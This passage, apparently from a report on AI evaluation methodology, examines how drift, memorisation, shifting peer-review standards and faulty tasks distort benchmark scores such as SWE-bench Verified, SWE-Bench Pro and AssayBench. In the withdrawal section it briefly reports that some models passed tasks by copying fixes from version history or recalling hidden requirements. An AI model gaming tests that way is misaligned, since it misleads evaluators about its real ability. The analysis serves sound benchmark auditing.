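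Scores from older models avoid these problems if the models were trained on neither group of tasks. The four models tested on SWE-rebench provide evidence about drift in this way. But a model that solves only 3% of the older tasks has little room to do worse on the newer ones. Older models may also do poorly with new libraries that a current model handles well, which would make the newer tasks look harder than they are for the current model.

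Item response models, which test designers use to compare exams, combine the results of many models. A common version gives the probability that a model solves a task as

*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. With *a* = 1, a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. Raising the difficulty by 0.5 reduces that to about 38%. If the same models attempt both groups of tasks, the evaluator can put all the difficulties on one scale.

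This requires results for each task from many models of different abilities. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-rebench* page has results for 6,271 tasks but only one model, so a failure could reflect either a hard task or a weak model. The models used to estimate difficulty must also not have seen the tasks in training, because any older tasks they have memorised will look easier than they are.

### The circularity of asking a model

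When a benchmark has thousands of tasks, evaluators often ask a language model to rate their difficulty. For SWE-rebench, Badertdinov and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B on the human labels from SWE-bench Verified to predict whether a bug would take more than an hour to fix. It was right on 81% of 413 test examples, up from 68% before fine-tuning. But 313 of the examples took an hour or less, so always predicting an hour or less would have been right 76% of the time. The fine-tuned model also predicted whether the issue was clear enough to solve and was right 79% of the time, slightly below the 80% from always giving the more common answer.

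A later version, *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026), relies on models even more. It keeps a task only if three language models all judge its description adequate, and one of the three also adds labels such as estimated difficulty. This lets the pipeline process tens of thousands of tasks, but the models' biases affect which tasks enter the benchmark.

The circularity matters most when the evaluator wants to measure memorisation. Suppose the rating model has memorised the fix for a hard old bug and therefore rates the bug as easy. The evaluator then matches it with a new bug that really is easy. A second model that also remembers the old fix solves both bugs, so the matched comparison shows no gap even though the model solved the old bug from memory.

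Using a rating model older than every task prevents this, though its ratings may be less accurate. People can also rate a random sample from each side of the split to check whether the model's errors differ between the two sides. An overall accuracy figure would not show that a model underrates only the older tasks.

According to *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026), the organisers filter tasks for difficulty as well as quality. A filter that keeps difficulty constant would hide any real change in the difficulty of ordinary bugs, and changing the filter could change scores even if the bugs had not become easier or harder.

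### AssayBench's later screens

*AssayBench* shows how much the items can change across a split. Each item describes a screen, an experiment that disrupted thousands of genes in human cells, and a model has to list the 100 genes with the strongest effect. The 1,349 training items come from before 2021, the 218 validation items from 2021 and the 334 test items from later years. A late test set contains 19 screens from five papers published after September 2025.

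The mix of experiments differs greatly between these sets. Studies of cell growth and survival make up 70% of the training entries but 13% of the test entries, while infection experiments rise from 3% to 32%. In the late set, 17 of the 19 screens measure molecular outputs such as gene activity, compared with about 12% of the test entries.

The benchmark's developers published no scores for the training set. The next table gives scores for the other three on a scale where 0 is a random ranking and 1 is a perfect one. The gene-frequency rule lists the genes that mattered most often in training screens of the same type, and the trained predictor is a small neural network.

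| Method | Validation | Test | Late test | Change from test to late test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.172 | 0.157 | 0.111 | −29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.166 | 0.147 | 0.098 | −33% |
| Gene-frequency rule | 0.169 | 0.133 | 0.089 | −33% |
| Trained predictor | 0.141 | 0.057 | 0.066 | +17% |

The developers note that the language models' scores fell more on the late screens than the trained predictor's did, and consider this consistent with memory of older papers. But the predictor had already lost 60% of its score between the validation and test sets, so its score had little room to fall further. The gene-frequency rule is a better comparison because it starts near the language models' scores and has no pretraining that could have exposed it to the papers. Its score fell by a third, about as much as GPT-5.4's and slightly more than Gemini 3 Pro's. Drift alone could therefore account for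 the fall in the language models' scores.

That does not rule out memory, because new kinds of experiment may affect the rule and the language models differently. Nineteen screens from five papers is also a very small sample. By another measure, the share of listed genes that had an effect, Gemini 3 Pro improved slightly on the late screens, from 22.3% to 23.4%.

Reweighting cannot fix the comparison, because about three quarters of the test entries belong to types of experiment missing from the late set. The evaluators could instead compare the 17 late screens of molecular outputs with the 39 test entries of the same type.

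The developers' stronger evidence for memory comes from citations. After they accounted for citation counts and the type of experiment, most of the apparent effect of publication year on Gemini 3 Pro's scores disappeared. Models probably trained on more text about highly cited work. But researchers may also cite a screen more because its results are clear and fit known biology, which would make it easier to predict. Repeating the analysis on the gene-frequency rule would test this. The rule isn't trained on the text of papers, so it should do better on highly cited screens only if those screens are easier to predict.

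### Rebuilt ImageNet test sets

Scores can fall sharply on new test items even when the items cover no newer topics and no model has memorised the old ones. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The ranking of the models barely changed, and improvements on the original tests carried over to the new ones. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and that years of tuning models against the same test had not caused the fall.

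Recht and colleagues (2019) tried to match the difficulty of their new ImageNet test set to the original by asking people whether each image showed the object in its label. When they selected images that more people recognised, most of the fall in model accuracy disappeared. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the original fall to noise in these ratings. Some images were harder than their ratings suggested and passed the selection because a few people happened to recognise them. After correcting for this, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point fall remained unexplained. Evaluators who use rough time estimates to match bugs by difficulty risk the same error.

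Stable rankings are some evidence that drift, not contamination, caused a fall in scores, because harder items usually affect all models while exposure varies between them. In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) tested search models on questions about LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications, using copies of code repositories from October 2024 and October 2025. Many of the relevant documents had moved to competing projects, but the models' rankings on the two copies correlated at up to 0.978. Stable rankings cannot rule out contamination, though, since all the models may have trained on the same leaked tasks.

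### When drift is part of the test

One objection to this adjustment is that users want to know how a model will perform on future work, which will include new subjects and unfamiliar libraries. For that purpose, the raw score on recent items is the better estimate. In the two-topic example, a laboratory whose work is 30% topic A and 70% topic B should expect the model to solve 49% of its tasks, so the adjusted score of 58% would be misleading.

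Measuring memorisation does need the adjustment, because none of the 9-point fall comes from memorisation. *AssayBench* splits its data by date partly to create a realistic change in the data, but also cites the fall on the late screens as a reason to suspect memorisation. The first use is reasonable, but the second requires adjusting for the change that the split was meant to introduce.

Even when the goal is prediction, recent items represent future work only if the mix of topics stays similar. A test built from ICLR 2025 papers would have contained almost nothing on test-time scaling, which had 323 submissions a year later. If evaluators publish the score and number of items for each topic, users can reweight the scores to match their own work.

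## Handling changes in reviewers' standards

Some benchmarks use review scores or acceptance decisions as their answer key. The meaning of these can change from year to year, whereas a reference fix for a 2023 bug still repairs the same code today. Accepted papers at ICLR had an average reviewer score of 6.43 in 2025 and 5.39 in 2026, according to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Statistics*, a page on a website that archives conference reviews. An average score of 5.4 was therefore well below that of a typical accepted paper in 2025 but typical in 2026. An AI judge that kept using the older scale would seem to have become too generous, and its reduced agreement with the reviewers would look like post-cutoff decay.

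### What changes from year to year

Changes in the review form are the easiest to check. ICLR changed its rating scale in 2020 (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020, *An Open Review of OpenReview*) and has changed the form's text fields four times since 2022 (Gusev, 2026, *Twice-Told Critiques*). Only the 2023 form had a separate field for clarity, quality, novelty and reproducibility. That year, half of the problems raised by more than one reviewer of the same paper involved clarity, novelty or reproducibility, up from 42% in 2022. If a benchmark used reviewers' criticisms as its answer key, a model would gain more from commenting on the clarity of 2023 submissions than of 2022 submissions.

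Reviewers also revise their scores, so the scores in a benchmark depend on when they were collected. *Paper Copilot* (Yang, Wei and Pei, 2025) found that 54.8% of ICLR 2025 papers had a change in their overall ratings during the discussion with authors. During the 2026 discussion, a malicious user exploited a software flaw to collect and release the names of authors and reviewers, and some reviewers felt pressured to change their scores. ICLR (2026) responded by resetting every score to its value before the authors had replied. The public scores therefore reflect the discussion for 2025 but not for 2026.

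Acceptance depends on the competition and the conference's rules as well as on the paper. ICLR accepted 31.7% of all submissions in 2025 and 27.0% in 2026. Some rejections are unrelated to quality. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML 2026 rejected 497 papers because an author who was also a reviewer had used AI under a policy that forbade it.

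The reviewer pool has changed too. Between 2017 and 2025, ICLR submissions grew from 490 to 11,672, and the number of area chairs (senior reviewers who weigh the reviews and recommend a decision) grew from 31 to 823. ICML now requires qualified authors to review. Xu and colleagues suggest that newer reviewers may lack the unwritten knowledge that experienced reviewers use to judge whether a paper is good enough.

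Changes in what a field regards as adequate evidence are the hardest to measure. A 2023 paper might have been accepted with results on a single model, while reviewers in 2026 might expect several. Review forms don't record such a shift, and the overall acceptance rate may not change. As submissions on test-time scaling multiplied between 2025 and 2026, ICLR's acceptance rate for them fell from 55.9% to 37.5%. Reviewers may have raised their demands as the topic became familiar, or newcomers to the topic may have submitted weaker papers.

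### Scores and decisions at ICLR

Xu and colleagues studied how scores relate to decisions on 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026. They fitted curves of the form

*P*(accept) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*β₀* + *β₁* × score))),

which reach 50% at a score of −*β₀*/*β₁*. With *β₀* = −11 and *β₁* = 2, for example, a paper has an even chance at 5.5. Between 2024 and 2026, as submissions grew from 7,237 to 18,790, this threshold fell by 0.33 to 1.09 points across the 14 research areas with data for all three years.

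ICLR accepted a smaller share of papers in 2026 than in 2025, so the fall in the threshold does not mean that acceptance became easier. The average score of all submissions dropped from 5.12 to 4.21 between those two years, which probably lowered the threshold too. The reset may explain part of that drop, because reviewers raise scores after authors' replies more often than they lower them. New rating options could also lower averages without any change in reviewers' opinions, for example if the form makes 4 instead of 5 the mark for a paper just below the bar. A fall in all 14 areas suggests a common cause of this kind more than 14 communities relaxing their standards separately. Xu and colleagues list growth in the reviewer pool, changes in the submissions and changes in decision policy as possible causes, but do not choose between them.

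A change of form cannot so easily explain movements in opposite directions. The acceptance rate for graph and geometry learning was 4.9 points above the conference average in 2024 and 5.9 points below it in 2026. A judge trained on the 2024 decisions could have learned to favour such papers and would then do worse on the 2026 decisions. Xu and colleagues stress that they cannot tell whether the quality of these submissions changed.

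Xu and colleagues also compared papers with nearly the same score. Around a score of 5.0, with all six years combined, ICLR accepted 52.6% of papers in the five most successful topics and 6.6% in the five least successful. These are the extremes of 55 topics, and combining years mixes differences between topics with changes over time. In 2026 alone, the median gap between two topics was 6.2 percentage points, about what chance would produce if each topic had 60 papers near that score and a true acceptance rate of 50%. A joint test of 146 topics provides better, though still modest, evidence of a real difference. It found that topic helps to predict acceptance even after allowing for score and year (*p* = 0.028 in a version that counts each paper once). The study is observational and covers only ICLR, and Xu and colleagues do not claim that papers with equal scores are equally good or that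 any adjustment for topic is unfair.

The relationship between scores and decisions has also changed. Yang and colleagues found that, for papers with a given average score, decisions generally became less predictable as ICLR grew, then much more predictable in 2025. They infer that area chairs with too many papers relied more on the averages. This change alone would make 2025 decisions easier for a model to predict from reviews.

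### Reviews written with AI

Gusev measured how often reviewers of the same paper raise the same problems. A language model listed the criticisms in each review, then grouped those that described the same problem. The overlap between two reviews is the number of problems they share divided by the number in the shorter list. If one review raises five problems, another raises eight, and they share one, the overlap is 20%. At ICLR, average overlap rose from 12.0% in the 2026 reviews to 21.3% in the 2027 reviews, which appeared in November 2026. A third review raised on average 5.46 problems that the other two had not, down from 6.12.

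Part of the 9.3-point rise in overlap between reviews is associated with AI-written text. A detector flagged 44.6% of the 2026 reviews and 62.7% of the 2027 ones, and two flagged reviews of a paper overlapped 4.5 points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Overlap between unflagged reviews rose by only 3.7 points, so Gusev associates the other 5.6 points with flagged reviews, but describes this split as accounting and not as an effect of AI use. The flags are uncertain because the detector also flagged 39.5% of human reviews that a model had only polished, and a second detector flagged about 17% of reviews in both years.

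The figures for 2020 to 2025 are not comparable with those for 2026 and 2027. Gusev's samples for the earlier years contain final reviews, mostly without withdrawn papers, while the later samples contain reviews saved during the discussion and include papers that were later withdrawn. Reading the rise from 9.1% in 2025 to 12.0% in 2026 as a trend would therefore mean comparing different stages of review. Gusev treats 2026 and 2027 as directly comparable because they share a stage, but the review form changed between them. The 2027 form had fields for "critical" strengths and weaknesses instead of just strengths and weaknesses, which may have led reviewers to concentrate on the same main faults. This could explain some of the rise among unflagged reviews, but it is less likely to explain the gap within a paper, since all of a paper's reviewers used the same form.

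Repetition affects an answer key in two ways. If the key is a list of criticisms, an AI reviewer may match it because a similar model helped to write it, and the key may then favour whichever model family reviewers used most. If the key is an average score, extra reviews add less information when their errors are correlated. With *n* reviews and a correlation of *ρ* between their errors, the average is worth about

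*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent reviews. Three reviews are worth 2.5 if *ρ* is 0.1, and only 1.7 if it is 0.4. Gusev measured shared criticisms, not correlated scores, so the real loss is unknown.

The best evidence on scores comes from a randomised trial at ICML 2026 and is more reassuring. One of the conference's two policies banned AI, and the other let reviewers use it to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge the work. Among 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, Kim and colleagues moved a random tenth to the ban. Those papers averaged 3.31 on a six-point scale, compared with 3.32 for the rest, and ICML accepted 27.0% of them, compared with 26.5%. In a second comparison, of 940 papers that had reviewers randomly assigned to each policy, scores differed between the policies by 0.002 points (95% interval −0.067 to 0.071). Reviews were 5.5% to 7%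 longer where the policy allowed AI.

Many reviewers broke the rules, so the trial measures the effect of a policy, not of AI use. In a later survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using AI, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported a use it did not allow. In a sample of reviews from the randomised reviewers, a detector classified 48.2% as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy. If the policies affected scores only through that 12.8-point difference, the trial is compatible with AI assistance raising a reviewer's score by up to 0.071/0.128, or about 0.55 points. The survey implies a much larger difference in use (22.5% against 91.5%) and so a limit of about 0.1, though it covered all kinds of reviewers and left out those whom ICML had caught breaking the ban.

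A trial within one year also cannot detect a change that affects both groups, such as all reviewers becoming stricter. For a benchmark, it is good evidence against a large jump in scores when a conference starts to allow limited AI use. It provides little evidence on whether AI changes which faults reviewers mention, which is what Gusev measured.

Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026) examined whether reviews have become worse in *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*. They sampled up to 1,000 reviews per year from each of three venues, including ICLR and NeurIPS, and used a language model to convert them to a common format. They scored each review by averaging six measures, such as length and the numbers of requests to the authors and explicit references to parts of the paper. The median score did not decline consistently at any venue. The scores correlated with human ratings at between 0.5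 and 0.8 on 100 reviews, so they are a reasonable but rough measure of quality.

The result is compatible with Gusev's, because each review can remain detailed while the reviews of a paper become more repetitive. The six measures do not capture repetition or whether a criticism is correct. Steady quality also does not imply steady standards, because a reviewer can demand more while writing an equally thorough review. The data from outside ICLR are also selective. NeurIPS releases reviews of rejected papers only if the authors agree, and Xu and colleagues found 17 accepted papers for every rejected one in the public NeurIPS data for 2024.

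### What a new acceptance rate does to the metrics

Suppose a judge is right about 70% of the papers that a conference accepts and 70% of those it rejects. The table shows the judge's results on 1,000 papers at two acceptance rates. Precision is the share of papers approved by the judge that the conference also accepted, and Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance.

| | 40% accepted | 25% accepted |
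|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers that the judge approves | 280 of 400 | 175 of 250 |
| Rejected papers that the judge approves | 180 of 600 | 225 of 750 |
| Precision | 61% | 44% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Judge's accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy of always rejecting | 60% | 75% |

Precision falls by 17 points even though the judge distinguishes the two groups as well as before. Its accuracy stays at 70%, which was 10 points better than always rejecting but is now 5 points worse.

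An evaluator can produce almost all of this difference within a single year by choosing which papers to include. ICLR 2026 accepted 5,340 papers and rejected 8,418, and authors withdrew another 5,134. The accepted papers were 27% of all submissions but 39% of the accepted and rejected papers combined. Evaluators should not compare precision or accuracy between benchmarks that have different rules on withdrawn papers.

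Accuracy can be misleading. *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic judges on ICLR 2025 papers. AIScientist's reviewer, running on an OpenAI model, had an accuracy of 69.7%, slightly above the 68.5% of DeepReview-14B, a model trained to review. But AIScientist's kappa was 0.12, about half of DeepReview-14B's 0.25. If the test papers had the conference's overall acceptance rate, a judge that rejected every paper would have been right about 68% of the time.

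In practice the judge's 70% would probably change too, because a higher bar moves middling papers from the accepted group to the rejected one. Suppose the 400 accepted papers in the table consist of 150 middling ones and 250 strong ones, and the judge approves 90 of the middling papers and 190 of the strong ones. If the conference then raises its bar and rejects the middling papers, 270 of the judge's 460 approvals become wrong, even though its verdicts haven't changed. Its precision falls to 41% and its accuracy to 67%.

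### The noise ceiling

Reviewers disagree, so even an ideal judge cannot match the answer key every time. In a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS (then NIPS), two groups of reviewers assessed the same papers. The results implied that only 43% of accepted papers would be accepted again if the process were repeated. Tran and colleagues estimated by simulation that the same rate for ICLR fell from 75% in 2017 to 66% in 2020. More reviews would help little, because area chairs differ in how they turn scores into decisions. With 2020's scores, the rate never passed 75% even with unlimited reviewers.

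In 2020, ICLR changed its scoring scale and lowered its acceptance rate. Tran and colleagues therefore raised the 2020 scores until the acceptance rate matched 2019's, and the decline remained almost the same. This adjustment accounts for the lower acceptance rate but not the new scale. The simulation also treats each paper's recorded average score as its true quality, although that average already contains noise, so the rates it produces are probably too high.

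A repeat rate gives a rough limit on a judge's accuracy. If a conference accepts a share *r* of papers and would accept a share *q* of those again, two committees agree on a share

*A* = 1 − 2*r*(1 − *q*)

of all papers. With *r* = 0.25 and *q* = 0.66, *A* is 83%. An ideal judge would do at least as well as a second committee, because it would always choose the more likely decision. Its accuracy lies between *A* and (1 + √(2*A* − 1))/2, which here is 91%. With the 2014 figure of 43%, two committees would agree on about 72% of papers, less than the 75% from rejecting everything, and an ideal judge could reach at most 83%.

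These limits apply to a judge that is given only the paper. If such a judge scores above the limit on pre-cutoff papers, it has probably memorized decisions or used a clue, such as the formatting of accepted papers.

A falling ceiling can also imitate post-cutoff decay. Tran and colleagues report that a standard measure of agreement between reviewers, Krippendorff's alpha, fell from 0.56 in 2017 to 0.39 in 2020. If alpha is roughly the correlation between two reviewers' scores, the highest correlation a judge can reach with the average of *n* reviewers is

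√(*n* × alpha/(1 + (*n* − 1) × alpha)).

For three reviewers, that limit fell from 0.89 to 0.81. This could explain a drop of 0.08 in a judge's correlation over those years without any effect from memory. Evaluators should calculate the limit separately for each year, using the actual number of reviews. Gusev's ICLR samples have 3.9 reviews per paper for 2026 and 3.1 for 2027, which alone lowers the limit slightly. But if reviewers increasingly use the same AI model, they may agree more without being more accurate, and the calculated limit will be too high.

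### Remedies and their costs

Ranking papers within a year and research area removes most effects of the review form and the overall acceptance rate. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a paper with an average score of 5.4 ranked above about 59% of submissions at ICLR 2025 and about 85% at ICLR 2026. The evaluator can then test whether a judge puts pairs of papers in the same order as the reviewers did. A model that Zheng and colleagues trained on such pairs ordered 64.5% of test pairs correctly.

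Ranking discards information about whether a whole year or area improved. Small areas also have few pairs to compare. Putting scores on a common scale does not make decisions comparable. When Xu and colleagues standardised scores within each area, 79% of the spread in acceptance rates between areas remained.

Another option is to recalibrate the judge's threshold so that it approves the same share of papers as the conference. Zheng and colleagues fixed the share at 31.4%, the average for ICLR 2023 and 2024, which was close to the 31.7% that ICLR accepted in 2025. In 2026 ICLR accepted only 27.0%. The same setting would then approve 314 of every 1,000 papers when only 270 were accepted, so at least 44 approvals would be wrong even with a perfect ranking. Using the new year's true rate avoids this problem but requires some of that year's decisions. Recalibration also hides any tendency of the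 judge to be too generous. SoundnessBench could not have shown its main finding, that models approve too many weak proposals, with a fixed approval rate.

Keeping only papers on which reviewers agreed raises the noise ceiling, but it makes the test easier and less representative. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) studied ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025. Among papers with low average scores, reviewers disagreed more about the accepted ones, perhaps because one enthusiastic reviewer was enough to get a paper accepted. Among papers with high averages, they disagreed more about the rejected ones. Filtering for agreement would therefore remove many cases in which the decision went against the average. It may also keep a different share of papers each year, particularly if AI makes reviews more alike. The filter does less harm in training. Zheng and colleagues trained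 only on pairs whose scores differed by at least 1.5 points, which gave the model clearer examples, but did not apply that minimum to the test papers.

The most direct remedy is relabelling, in which one panel scores old and new papers in random order, using the same form and without seeing the original decisions. If paper averages have a standard deviation of 1.15 points, as at ICLR 2026, detecting a 0.3-point difference with 80% power takes about 230 papers from each period. With three reviewers per paper, that is nearly 1,400 reviews.

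Having a new panel review old papers does not recreate the original standards. Panel members in 2026 may recognise older papers and know which ideas succeeded, and they may fault a 2023 paper for omitting experiments that became routine later. The panel also needs the versions that the original reviewers read. Scoring a model against the panel's judgments measures its agreement with the panel, so the score cannot show whether the model predicts what a conference would have decided.

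Xu and colleagues mention a method that takes fewer resources, in which reviewers from different groups score a shared set of anchor papers. If reviewers in successive years scored the same anchors, evaluators could use the change in the average score to estimate how far the scale had moved. For example, if the anchors average 5.5 one year and 4.6 the next, the evaluator can add 0.9 to the later scores. Conferences would have to arrange this in advance, and reviewers might recognise papers that had already circulated for a year.

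Ranking papers within a year and area is the best default for measuring memorisation, because it needs no new labels and a change in the acceptance rate barely affects it. A small relabelled sample can show whether reviewers' preferences within an area have also changed. If the benchmark tests how well a model predicts real decisions, the evaluator should keep the original labels and report each year's acceptance rate and noise ceiling beside the score.

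## Refreshing, retiring and reporting on a benchmark

Even a benchmark with accurate dates and stable labels goes out of date, because each new model is trained on more recent data. Suppose a benchmark released in July 2026 has 100 bug-fixing tasks from each month between January and June. All 600 come after the training data of Claude Haiku 4.5, which ends in July 2025. Only the 200 from May and June come after GPT-6 Astra's cutoff of 30 April 2026, and none come after the training data of Claude Fable 5.1, which runs to June.

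Adding tasks helps, but newer models may have trained on the older ones. If the organisers add *r* tasks a month and test a model *g* months after its training data ended, about *r* × *g* tasks are new to it, regardless of the benchmark's total size. At 100 tasks a month and a gap of four months, that is about 400 tasks, barely enough to detect a 10-point difference between the model's scores on new and older tasks.

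### Four ways to continue

The most common approach is to keep collecting recent tasks. The original SWE-bench took a lot of manual work to build, according to *Live-SWE-agent* (2025), while SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench use software agents to find issues and set up the projects. Automation makes tasks easy to collect, but someone still has to check them, and Chen and colleagues find that live benchmarks often neglect this step. In LatestEval, which generates reading questions from new articles, human annotators found that about 10% of the questions misrepresented the text or had no answer in it. Newly collected tasks can also repeat old ones, since competitions reuse problems.

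A held-out set can last longer because its owner never publishes the tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) has two private sets alongside its 731 public tasks. One has 858 tasks from 12 open-source projects, and the other has 276 from the private code of start-ups. Only the second set has private answers, because the fixes for the first are in public repositories. Deng and colleagues chose open-source projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code. They expected these terms to discourage AI companies from training on the projects. The licences did not fully protect the public tasks, since OpenAI found some contamination in them with its recall probe.

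Experts can also write tasks from scratch, so that no public source document exists. OpenAI did this for GDPval, a test of professional work that trained reviewers grade, and calls the approach resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. Outsiders usually can't check such tests. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) gives the example of "Expert-SWE (Internal)", on which OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI published no results for other companies' models and did not explain how it had chosen or checked the tasks.

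The fourth option is to ask questions that nobody can answer yet. ForecastBench adds forecasting questions every day from sources such as prediction markets. For research tasks, evaluators can record predictions before the relevant papers appear or before they run an experiment themselves, as with the unpublished projects that Wen and colleagues used. Such questions give the strongest protection against memorised answers, but the results may arrive after the model is obsolete. The method also suits prediction much better than reimplementation or bug fixing.

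Testing a closed model exposes private tasks to its developer, because the evaluator has to send each prompt to the developer's servers. An agent also sends the contents of every file it opens. The hidden tests and reference fix can stay on the evaluator's machine, but the developer receives the model's attempts, and a correct attempt is as useful for training as the answer key. A contract can forbid the developer to keep or train on this material, though the evaluator can rarely verify compliance. Chen and colleagues describe a technical alternative, TRUCE, which uses confidential computing to hide the test from the developer and the model's parameters from the evaluator. It requires extra computation and careful management of encryption keys. Open-weight models avoid the problem because evaluators can run them on their own machines.

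| Method | Main cost | Who can check the tasks | What the developer's servers receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular refreshes | Continual collection and checking | Anyone, after publication | Tasks that are or will soon be public |
| Private held-out set | Security and central grading | The owner and chosen auditors | Prompts, opened files and the model's attempts |
| Privately written tasks | Experts' time for writing and often for grading | The owner and chosen auditors | The same, for tasks with no earlier public source |
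| Questions without answers | Waiting for outcomes or running experiments | Anyone, once the outcome is known | The question and the prediction, but no answer |

Most research benchmarks do best with a regularly refreshed public set and a smaller private set. Outsiders can inspect the public tasks, and a score that rises much faster on them than on the private tasks is a warning sign.

### The withdrawal of two benchmarks

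OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three people rating each one. They flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject correct solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any rater reported a serious problem, which removed 68.3%, and chose 500 of the rest. It also warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks.

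By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI then examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that this is about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The true share may be higher, because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on Verified because of these faults and because models had memorised fixes. It recommended the public part of SWE-Bench Pro instead.

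*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected the next day. It described an audit of 100 random Pro tasks, done with Claude's help, which found many tests that barely checked the requested feature. One task required a wrong answer. The developers of a program called flipt had mistakenly made its "is not one of" operator behave like "is one of", and the benchmark had copied tests written before they fixed the mistake.

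In mid-June, Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, removed Pro from its coding index because some models had copied fixes from the version history. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the switch to DeepSWE raised OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points, putting it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

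The best score on Pro's public tasks had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, describes an audit in which an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and teams of five engineers per task judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of Pro without naming a replacement. Ganhotra criticises OpenAI for not publishing its label for each task, since others could have used the labels to recalculate their scores.

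Other groups have since repaired Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%) and kept 642. Because a repair could also address a lesser fault, the 66% is not an estimate of how many tasks were broken in OpenAI's sense. The paper also found that long lists of requirements in the task descriptions often transcribed the reference fix. Deng and colleagues had added these lists to make the tasks fair, and state that the lists never leak solutions. A model could therefore find part of the fix in the task description, without drawing on its training data or the version history.

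### Why the gap did not measure contamination

When Pro came out, the leading models scored over 70% on Verified and about 23% on Pro. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) presents this as a striking contrast between contaminated and contamination-resistant tests, though it acknowledges that Pro's harder tasks explain some of the gap. It also attributes the 23% to private commercial code, but that score comes from Pro's public tasks, whose source code any crawler can collect. Models could therefore have seen both sets of tasks.

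The two benchmarks differ in many other ways. In Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines. Pro excludes such small changes, and its reference fixes average 107 lines across about four files. Scale AI, which built Pro, says on Scale Labs that scores fall because Pro is harder and more realistic.

GPT-5's score on the same tasks also ranged from 8.4% to 41.8% because of test conditions unrelated to contamination. The original 23.3% was for the medium reasoning setting, with a limit of 50 steps and $2. At the high setting, the model scored 25.9% under those limits and 41.8% in the main results of the revised paper. It scored 8.4% when Deng and colleagues removed their added requirements and interface details. The rise to 80.3% probably reflects more generous limits as well as better models and any memorised or copied fixes.

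Selecting different tasks can have an equally large effect on scores. GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on Verified, and contamination is not a plausible explanation for the difference. OpenAI found that scores had risen within bands of similar difficulty, as one would expect after removing impossible tasks.

The gap between Pro's public and commercial tasks is closer to a useful comparison, but it is also weak evidence. The best scores were 23.3% on the public tasks and 17.8% on the commercial ones. The margin of error is about as large as this 5.5-point difference, and the commercial projects may be harder. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) proposes a better design that compares benchmark tasks with matched tasks from the same repositories, chosen without looking at the results. Its broader audit of SWE-bench Verified and a leaderboard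 of agent benchmarks found many places where contamination was possible but fewer confirmed cases.

### How faulty tests reward memory

One Verified task is to change a program that draws diagrams of Python code so that it recognises type hints. The hidden tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions. A programmer who solves the problem but gives the function a different name fails, while a model trained on the finished project may recall the right name and pass.

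Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 100 tasks have such a hidden requirement, and two equally skilled models each solve 56 of the other 80. One was not trained on the projects and passes 1 of the 20 by luck. The other has memorized enough names from them to pass 10. The scores are 57% and 66%, and the 9-point lead looks like better programming. As models improve on the fair tasks, the unfair ones make up more of those left unsolved. A model that solved everything in Verified except the 82 faulty tasks would score 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the 80.9% that the best model had reached.

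OpenAI's figures for Pro suggest a similar problem. The model scored 80.3%, passing about 587 tasks. The engineers' count leaves 482 sound tasks, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. In about 69 tasks, the main fault was lenient tests, which an incomplete solution could pass. That leaves at least 36 passes on tasks with overly strict tests or with vague or misleading descriptions. Using the AI agents' count, the minimum is 26. Memory could explain these passes, but the model may also have guessed the requirement or copied the fix from the version history. The reviewers may also have judged some fair tasks too harshly.

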